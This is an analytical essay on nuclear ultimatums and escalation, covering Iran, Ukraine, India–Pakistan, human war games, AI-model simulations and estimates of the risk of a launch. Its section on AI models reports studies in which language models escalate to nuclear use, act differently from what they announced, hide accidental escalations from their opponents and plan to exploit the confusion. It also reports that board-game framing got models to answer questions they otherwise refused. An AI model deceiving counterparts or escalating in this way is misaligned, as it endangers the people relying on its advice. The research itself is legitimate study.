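An agreement followed that month. PBS reports that Qatar, which had refused to mediate while Iran was firing at it, joined the mediation in May, and that Egypt's intelligence chief opened a line of communication with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The deal was meant to restore shipping, lift the blockade and start talks on Iran's nuclear programme. It lasted about three weeks before fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States soon restored the blockade.

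In October Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said that his government had offered to reopen the strait if the blockade ended, and that Trump had refused (ABC News, 2026, *Iran remains open to talks with US under Pakistan-brokered deal, envoy says*). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, described the position in November as "a frozen war of rival blockades". On 4 December Sharif was in Tehran, offering to host new talks (Abbasi, 2026, *Pakistan offers to host fresh US-Iran peace talks in Islamabad*). Eight months after the ultimatum was issued, Iran still had not met the ultimatum's central demand.

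### Threats without a date: Ukraine

Russia has made many nuclear threats over Ukraine since February 2022, but it has not tied them to a deadline. As his army invaded, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen". Three days later he put his nuclear forces on what he called a special mode of combat duty.

The most serious scare came that autumn, when Ukraine was retaking territory quickly. In September Putin called up reservists, announced he was annexing four Ukrainian regions and said he would use all available means to defend Russian land. "This is not a bluff," he added. American officials took the threat more seriously after they learned that Russian commanders had discussed when and how they might use a nuclear weapon. They privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and in November the CIA's director, William Burns,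 met his Russian counterpart in Turkey. Xi Jinping publicly opposed using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon. Foreign warnings may have restrained Putin, or he may never have intended to use one. His army got its soldiers back across the Dnipro river largely intact, so the collapse that American officials feared would trigger a nuclear strike did not happen. We cannot tell from this episode what he would have done if the soldiers had been trapped.

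The threats' effect on Ukraine's supporters is easier to see. NATO governments did not send their armies to fight, although President Joe Biden had ruled that out before the invasion. They hesitated over tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, then supplied them one after another. In November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Putin issued a looser nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The threats seem to have delayed the weapons but did not stop them, and the delay mattered a good deal on the battlefield.

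On 1 October 2026 Putin told a conference in Moscow that escalating retaliation "leads to a fatal point of no return", which might come quickly and unexpectedly. He blamed arrogance and overconfidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since Putin described a danger that might escape everyone's control. But it could also be a sincere warning, and listeners cannot tell which.

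In late November Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and its supporters had "formally" already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He said the president always weighs whether a response would be proportionate to the damage, according to Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026). *Медведев допустил упреждающий удар ядерным оружием* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, reported that he also allowed for a pre-emptive strike if Russia came under massive attack.

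Medvedev's argument is a clever way to restore credibility to a weakened threat. Opponents had crossed many of Russia's red lines and concluded that they were bluffs. But if the president has been choosing restraint case by case, he could still be willing to launch. The drawback is that when everything is left to the president's discretion, opponents have very little idea where to stop.

Days earlier, on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi had met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and they announced no arms control talks. The text did not mention Ukraine or Iran, and Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Five nuclear powers, including Russia, had endorsed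 the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. Endorsing it evidently does not stop a government from making nuclear threats.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 without either side issuing a nuclear ultimatum. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan denied involvement, but India blamed it and suspended the treaty that divides their shared rivers between them. Pakistan said that stopping its water would be an act of war and that it would respond across "the complete spectrum of national power". Most listeners took this to include nuclear weapons.

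On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan that it said militants were using. Air combat, drone attacks and shelling followed, and on 10 May each side hit the other's air bases. One of India's targets, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. That morning Pakistani officials said the prime minister had called a meeting of the council that controls the weapons. The defence minister later denied there was any such meeting. A ceasefire began the same afternoon.

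Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, but India said the two armies had arranged it directly. The report of the council meeting may have been meant as a signal to Washington as much as to Delhi, because American officials were phoning both governments that day. Two days later the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

Both governments could conclude that their own boldness worked. India had bombed deep inside a nuclear-armed state and stopped without a nuclear reply, while Pakistan had got a ceasefire within hours of hinting at its nuclear weapons. If both draw that conclusion, they may start the next crisis at a higher level of escalation.

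### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Individual cases like these can support almost any theory, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. Two studies published in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* seem to contradict each other. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states are no better than others at using threats to make an opponent change its behaviour. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* found that the side with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a nuclear crisis.

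| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | The larger arsenal and the smaller one |
| What counts as success | The target meets every demand and the sender needs little force | The state achieves its basic goals in the crisis |
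| Success rates | 20% and 32% | 54% and 15% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state that makes a demand, usually of a country without them. Kroenig instead looks only at disputes in which both sides have nuclear weapons, and asks whether having more of them helps.

They also count different things as success. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition, Khrushchev's deadlines failed. By Kroenig's, the United States can win such a crisis by staying where it was, and a state can also win by taking back territory by force. At Kargil in 1999, Indian soldiers retook mountain posts by assault while American pressure helped to push Pakistan out. That kind of outcome is a victory in a crisis, but it is little evidence of whether a threat worked.

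Kroenig's explanation fits Powell's formula. A state with more weapons can destroy some of the other side's before they are fired, so it expects to lose less in a war and can accept more risk. If superiority cut the loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 800, to use invented numbers again, resolve would rise from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Critics reply that no leader calculates so precisely when his cities could be destroyed. But in Powell's auction, the side that both governments know to be more determined wins outright, so even a small advantage could matter if it were obvious.

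The bigger weakness is how little evidence there is. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of opponents seen from each side, and some pairs come from the same crisis. The side with more weapons won 14 times in 26, and the side with fewer won 4 times. If a different reading of the history gave three of those 14 wins to the side with fewer weapons, the win rates would be 42 and 27 per cent, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Much also depends on the United States, which had the larger arsenal and, over Berlin, the easier task of refusing to move.

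Sechser and Fuhrmann's results have a different problem, because governments choose when to threaten. A nuclear state may get small concessions without asking for them and make open demands only in the hard cases, which would lower its success rate even if its weapons helped. Sechser and Fuhrmann also count a threat as successful only if the target meets every demand, so partial successes count as failures. Under that rule, Trump's ultimatum to Iran failed, although it ended in a ceasefire.

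I think both findings can be roughly right. A larger arsenal may make a state harder to coerce in a dispute with another nuclear power, but do little to help it take something from a country determined to keep it. Neither study includes enough open nuclear threats with deadlines for us to learn much about ultimatums specifically.

### What a dropped deadline teaches

A state that issues ultimatums and lets the deadlines pass will probably find it harder to frighten anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a target thinks the sender is equally likely to be firm or soft, and that when a deadline runs out, a firm sender attacks 60 per cent of the time and a soft one 5 per cent. Each time a deadline passes without an attack, the target becomes more confident that the sender is soft.

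| Deadlines dropped so far | Target's estimate that the next one will bring an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 6% |

If the target would lose 10 by conceding and 50 in an attack, it should concede only when the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. After two dropped deadlines it should stand firm. The sender can try to make up for the dropped deadlines by threatening something worse. If the target would lose 500 in the attack, it should concede when the chance is above 2 per cent. A 6 per cent chance is then more than enough, provided that the target thinks the larger attack is as likely as the smaller one, but it will probably think it less likely. Trump's threats grew in this way between 21 March and 7 April, from power plants to a whole civilisation, and each was harder to believe than the last.

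The evidence on how governments learn is mixed. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found from American and British records of the Berlin crises that officials kept taking Khrushchev's threats seriously after he had dropped his deadlines, because they judged him by Soviet military power and by what he had at stake. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), found in a statistical study that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Both could be true, since leaders may focus on the forces they face during a crisis but have more reason to consider the past when deciding whether to start a dispute.

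How a sender drops a deadline also matters. If he extends it because talks are going well or a mediator has asked him to, he can claim that the pressure is working. He can't claim that if he lets it pass after a flat refusal. Mathes (2026) counts Trump among the modern presidents who have made the most aggressive public threats, and notes that he has retreated from many of them. Pakistan's request for two more weeks made one of those retreats look like a favour.

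Iran's leaders had reason to doubt that the next deadline would also be empty. In the spring of 2025 Trump had given them 60 days to make a nuclear deal. Israel attacked on day 61, and American bombers joined in nine days later, shortly after Trump said he would decide within two weeks.

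## What happens when people or AI models play out a nuclear crisis?

Real nuclear ultimatums are too rare to show how leaders usually respond to them, and researchers can't rerun a crisis such as October 1962 with a longer deadline. Governments have therefore had officials act out imaginary nuclear crises since the 1950s, and in the past few years researchers have done the same with AI models. The results range from players refusing to use nuclear weapons at all to half a billion simulated deaths, and much of the difference comes from who plays and how the game is scored.

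### Officials and officers

Proud Prophet, a secret American war game that began on 13 June 1983, tested several strategies for nuclear war with the Soviet Union, from a single demonstration shot to a strike on the Soviet leadership. Schelling helped design it. Officials and officers played both sides, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly made some of the American decisions themselves.

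Paul Bracken, who kept a record of the game, later wrote that the American side fired a few nuclear weapons in the hope that the Soviet side would accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team fired back with many more, and the exchange grew until about half a billion people had died. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), an article on an American politics blog, describes an earlier stage, when casualties had already passed those of the Second World War even though both sides had tried to spare the continental United States and European Russia. Neither side would consider surrender. The players had become angry, although the strategies they were testing assumed calm opponents.

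The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report on Proud Prophet. According to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, public accounts rest mainly on Bracken's book, an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and one newspaper article. The game is good evidence that limited strikes can escalate out of control even when professionals are playing, but one game is not enough to estimate how often they would.

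Reid Pauly studied declassified records of about two dozen war games that American officials and officers played in the early decades of the Cold War. Few teams used nuclear weapons, and those that did were facing a nuclear-armed opponent. Players were reluctant to use the weapons even against opponents who had none. They usually said they feared retaliation or doubted that the weapons would achieve much. In the surveys about Iran, by contrast, around half of the public chose a nuclear strike. One possible reason for the gap is that players have to defend their choices to colleagues and deal with the other side's reply, while people answering a survey do neither.

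Officials sometimes choose to use nuclear weapons in these exercises. In February 2020 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, took part in a short exercise in which Russia fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a NATO site. The person playing the president responded with a low-yield weapon against a Russian target, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real*. Defence officials described the exercise to reporters the next day, so it may have been partly a message to Moscow.

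### The same crisis, many times

To avoid relying on a single game, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same crisis repeatedly with 580 players. Their study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), put small teams in charge of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a dispute with another. The researchers varied what teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams had a secret way to disable the other side's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable.

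The researchers found no sign that fear of losing control of its weapons gave a team an immediate reason to strike first, although many strategists would expect such a team to fire early. Teams that had a cyber weapon were more worrying, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let subordinates or machines launch, which raises the risk of an accident later. Because the researchers deliberately varied the cyber weapons, they could attribute these differences to the weapons more confidently than anyone can draw conclusions from Proud Prophet.

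### Guardian Tiger III

*Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes Guardian Tiger III, a recent exercise that included an ultimatum. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran it for the US Defense Department. More than 100 people from seven countries, mostly officials and officers, took part for three days. Current and former American officials played North Korea, China and Russia.

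The exercise was set in 2032, during a war that North Korea did not seem to be winning. By design, North Korea made a limited nuclear attack in each of the four turns.

| Turn | North Korean nuclear attack | American and South Korean response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nuclear torpedo sinks a South Korean warship | Conventional strikes destroy the Kim family's villas at Wonsan |
| 2 | A thermonuclear weapon explodes above the island of Dokdo | Conventional strikes, and nuclear-capable aircraft without warheads move to Kunsan air base |
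| 3 | A very small weapon puts Osan air base out of action | A limited conventional and nuclear attack, with an ultimatum to stop fighting |
| 4 | Several tactical weapons hit Kunsan and destroy the aircraft | After Pyongyang rejects the ultimatum, strikes to end the regime |

The last strikes led to combat with Chinese forces and triggered retaliation that North Korea had planned in advance, and the exercise ended there.

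The American and South Korean players chose to attack the villas with conventional weapons because that seemed milder than a nuclear strike, and they made clear that they were not trying to kill Kim. The North Korean team thought the attack was disproportionate. A nuclear strike on a ship or a port would have seemed to them both less escalatory and more resolute. The two sides disagreed about which step was bigger, so a response that one side meant as restrained could look like a major escalation to the other.

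The ultimatum also contradicted American policy, which was that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime. The offer would have left the regime in power after several such attacks. The players debated this at length before giving Kim a last chance. To accept the offer, a North Korean leader would have had to believe that the United States was abandoning its declared policy, so the promise may have been as hard to trust as the threat.

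*A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Gilbert and Imai, 2025) describes two earlier exercises in the Guardian Tiger series that also dealt with limited nuclear attacks. In one game in the series, the United States did not use nuclear weapons after North Korea had used one, and the war ended with Kim in power and able to claim a victory (Global Security Review, *A Nuclear Umbrella in Peril*). Lauren Gilbert, who worked on the series, said that American players hesitated in all three exercises and tended to assume that any nuclear use would be only a demonstration (AFCEA, *Indo-Pacific Experts*).

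Garlauskas treats the hesitation as a failure to prepare that could tempt an opponent to strike. But the war stopped in the game where Washington held back, and it ended in a larger nuclear attack in the game where Washington fired. Two games with different scenarios are not enough to show whether holding back is the better policy. Guardian Tiger III also cannot show how likely North Korea is to use a nuclear weapon, because the organisers decided in advance that it would.

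### Three AI models and 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, replaced the players with large language models, AI systems that generate text. *AI Arms and Influence* reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

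The models led two imaginary states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 and a much larger army. Every turn, each model assessed the crisis in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

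Each model had 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. It saw a description of each option but no number. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
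| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening cities or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 20 of the 21 games. This count slightly overstates the use of weapons, because two of the options above that level were threats against cities rather than attacks. Payne says models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear weapons may have been used in as few as 17 games.

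All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents escalated its choices, which were a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats or strikes. When a model moved to tactical nuclear use or higher, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 27 per cent preceded a de-escalation. These figures would be better evidence about deterrence if we knew how often the models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

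In about 650 choices, no model ever made a concession or withdrew, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which the models did 45 times.

### What a deadline did to the models

In twelve of the games, the models faced a fixed last turn. In one scenario, for example, mining permits ran out after 15 turns and the side with more territory took everything. The other nine games could last up to 40 turns.

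Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it usually said it would show restraint and did, so opponents learned that they could safely push harder. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In the contest over mining permits, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, writing that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It won the game.

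GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made its later escalation more effective. In two games with deadlines, Gemini's written forecasts cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted no all-out attack on the turn when one came. A government could make the same mistake if it assumed a deadline was empty because several earlier ones had been dropped.

Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but lost four of six when there was one. It beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Its average level of escalation hardly changed, so its results got worse mainly because its opponents behaved differently.

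The evidence that deadlines caused this is weaker than the change in results suggests. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against other models, and all six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, defeat meant the end of the government and the nation's independence, and in another, an enemy nuclear strike might be hours away. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story.

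### How the models read accidents

When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that model was told that the change was an accident, while its opponent just saw the more severe action. Such accidents happened at least once in 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the instructions suggested considering this. Several planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "madman" window because the other side might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence of the other leader's character.

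Jervis described the same tendency in governments, but in Payne's game the opponent had almost no other information to judge by. The record given to each model labelled a large gap between announcement and action a "major escalation", and it kept the worst examples long after ordinary turns had dropped out. Pakistan's officers in 2022 could at least check whether Indian troops were moving, and India admitted its mistake within two days.

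A self-imposed limit gives little protection against accidents. On the second-to-last turn of a game about the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident in the game turned them into an attack on cities.

### Do models behave like people?

In the most direct comparison between people and AI models, published in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The scenario did not include nuclear weapons. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices.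 Simulations that don't reflect such traits are a poor guide to crises in which, as Pauly and McDermott argue, a great deal depends on the individual leader.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

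The eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap arises because each of his games involved many choices. His games averaged about 16 turns, with both sides choosing each turn. If every choice had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would have included it. The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's scoring, his scenarios and the way each side's escalation prompted the other's.

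The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put the same question to the same model five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often.

### A different language, a different answer

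*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how much the language of the question affects whether a model recommends a launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last round of a contest over resources with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Launching always won and carried no risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Each figure below comes from 30 runs.

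| Model and situation | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level with the opponent | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already certain to win | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already certain to win | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, already certain to win | 100% | 97% |

When Claude Sonnet worked in Japanese, it often wrote about the moral cost of killing millions of people, though the instructions did not mention it. The language it reasoned in had more effect than the language of the question. When it was asked in English but told to reason in Japanese, it launched 37 per cent of the time when it was already certain to win. When it was told to reason in English, it launched 93 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when no language was specified. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever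 the language.

Wording can also make a model escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of an earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, dealt with each other for 14 days. Rivera's team had found that all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and told it to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Escalation scores fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Setting the model to give less random answers cut the scores by up to 48 per cent.

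They conclude that it is too early to call for limits on using such models in national security, because simple instructions can control them. But all eight countries in the experiment had the same instructions, so it did not test what happens when a calm country faces an aggressive one. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was calm and lost every game against another model. The instructions that made the models restrained added fewer than fifty words, so a similarly short addition could presumably make them aggressive.

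### What the rules reward

Nobody dies in a simulation, and the scoring in Payne's game also ignores simulated deaths. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' armed forces, but a model lost nothing extra when its cities were destroyed. Powell's formula shows how much this matters. In the earlier illustration, where nuclear war counted as a loss of 1,000, a government's resolve was about 2 per cent. If war counted as a loss of only 10, the same as giving way, its resolve would be 20 ÷ 20, or 100 per cent, and a player in that position, human or AI, should never back down.

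Other rules had a similar effect. A threat to destroy cities earned much less territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a model that wanted such a threat to count had a reason to use one first. Every game ended with a winner, and no rule allowed the two sides to settle, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. A side that conceded lost territory and could not get peace in return. These rules make the models' refusal to concede less surprising.

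The instructions may also have encouraged the models to play a character. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini made some of its remarks about exploiting its reputation for unpredictability while playing that leader. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. That is a good argument that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would act if the rules made nuclear war worse than defeat.

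Players also know they are in a game. This could make people bolder, because nothing is at stake, or more careful, because colleagues and superiors are watching. The effect on models is easier to see. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game. His launch rates therefore describe what the models do in games. An official who directly asked one of the models that refused would have received different advice, or none.

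Newer models have superseded all three models in Payne's tournament; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Lamparth's team tested; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.7 in the nuclear benchmark; and the Claude 4.6 models in the language study. The newer models may be more or less cautious. One sentence could change an older model's answer from restraint to attack, so its results are not a safe guide to how its successor will behave.

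People already use simulations in arguments about weapons. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, ran an exercise on a nuclear conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, and then ran AI simulations of it. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, conclude that a limited nuclear war could settle into a fragile balance, with both sides strongly tempted to escalate but anxious to avoid all-out war. They recommend a stronger American nuclear force in the region. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, the original exercise gave China an advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons, which limited the American side's options. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents and still lost to every other model it played. Neither result is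 a sound basis for deciding how many warheads a country needs.

Games are better for finding mistakes that planners had not thought of than for measuring how common those mistakes are. One such mistake is the belief that bombing a dictator's villas is milder than a nuclear strike on a port. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat a crisis many times and change one thing at a time, as Schneider and her colleagues did with cyber weapons. Payne's scenarios could be tested this way by playing each one with and without its deadline, and again with a score that counted deaths.

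## How likely is a launch, and what would lower the odds?

Simulated crises are a poor way to measure how likely a nuclear war is, so estimates come from leaders, intelligence agencies, mathematical models and panels of forecasters. Most yearly estimates are below 1 per cent, but some for a single crisis are 50 per cent or higher. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events.

### Guesses made in a crisis

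After the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy put the chance that it would have ended in war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) uses the lower figure. Kennedy did not know about the short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba, which were a reason for a higher estimate, or that Khrushchev had been considering withdrawal since 25 October, which was a reason for a lower one.

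Sources disagree about the condition attached to the American estimate for autumn 2022. According to Sanger, in *Biden’s Armageddon Moment*, the CIA warned that the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise to 50 per cent or more if Ukrainian forces broke through and looked ready to retake Crimea. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, citing a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that the figure applied if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian soldiers in Kherson.

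In both versions, the 50 per cent chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon that autumn applied only if Ukraine won such a victory. If the chance of that victory was 10 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of a nuclear strike by this route was 5 per cent. The estimate also concerned a battlefield weapon, which might or might not have led to a larger war. Bugos (2022) reported in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* that American officials disagreed about what the Russian discussions meant.

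The number influenced policy anyway. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) links it to the American warnings to Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that some of the reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons arose because even a rise in the risk from 5 to 15 per cent would have been extremely serious.

### Multiplying alarms by crises

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk of a war that starts when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The method is the one engineers use for reactor accidents that have never happened. They work out which failures would have to coincide and how likely each one is. In the paper's model, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to take it seriously enough to involve the leader, and the leader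 has to decide to fire.

The alarm data come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers evaluated 43 to 255 possible threats and held either no threat assessment conferences or two. The calculation assumes that a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis happens about once in fifty years, or at most three times, and lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a single alarm that officers cannot explain in time is enough to reach the leader.

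The model's median estimate is a 0.9 per cent chance of war each year. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the estimate falls to 0.3 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90 per cent ranges of 0.02 to 7 per cent for the first and 0.001 to 5 per cent for the second.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire, because none ever has. For steps that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues used a standard statistical rule: after *n* successes, the average chance of failure is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). They knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching on a false alarm, Yeltsin's in 1995, and Podvig doubts even that one. By this rule, a single case of restraint gives a one-in-three chance that the next leader in that position will fire. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate.

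### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

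The superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on questions that were resolved within six months. Older expert forecasts are hard to score. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None happened, but the estimate also implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

The median participant said their estimate would roughly triple if a conflict between Russia and the United States killed 500 people. The median expert put the chance of such a conflict by 2030 at 5 per cent, and the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25 per cent.

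Another group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, according to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause.

The next table shows these estimates as yearly chances, with the total over 80 years if the yearly chance never changed. The first row is an illustration.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance over 80 years |
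|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 4% |
| Experts, 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 18% |
| False-alarm model, crises only | 0.3% | 21% |
| Forecasters in 2022, full-scale war | 0.35% | 24% |
| False-alarm model, all times | 0.9% | 51% |

The first row is based on the chance of getting through all 80 years safely, which is 0.999 to the power of 80, or about 92 per cent, leaving a risk of about 8 per cent. A real risk would not be spread evenly. Eight crises with a 1 per cent chance of war each would also give a total risk of about 8 per cent, even if the years between them were safe.

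### Why the experts are so far apart

The Carnegie Endowment study looked at how such disagreements arise. In 2024 its researchers gave 36 experts and forecasters invented crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation from each stage to the next. In the later stages, 100 more people died, the opponent put its nuclear forces on alert and then used a nuclear weapon in the region, the United States used a nuclear weapon, and there was a nuclear attack on an American state.

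Small disagreements about each of these five steps become huge when the probabilities are multiplied. If each step has a 10 per cent chance, the last stage would be expected once in 100,000 such crises, but at 1 per cent it would be expected once in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, the highest estimate was about a hundred billion billion (10²⁰) times the lowest.

The model allowed sixteen routes by which a crisis could end in an attack on an American state. Participants were on average 70 to 75 per cent sure which route a crisis would take if it ended that way. But for each scenario, different participants chose different routes as the most likely, with between five and eight routes named in all. At least some of their confidence must be misplaced, and any one participant's estimate is of little use.

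### Control or luck?

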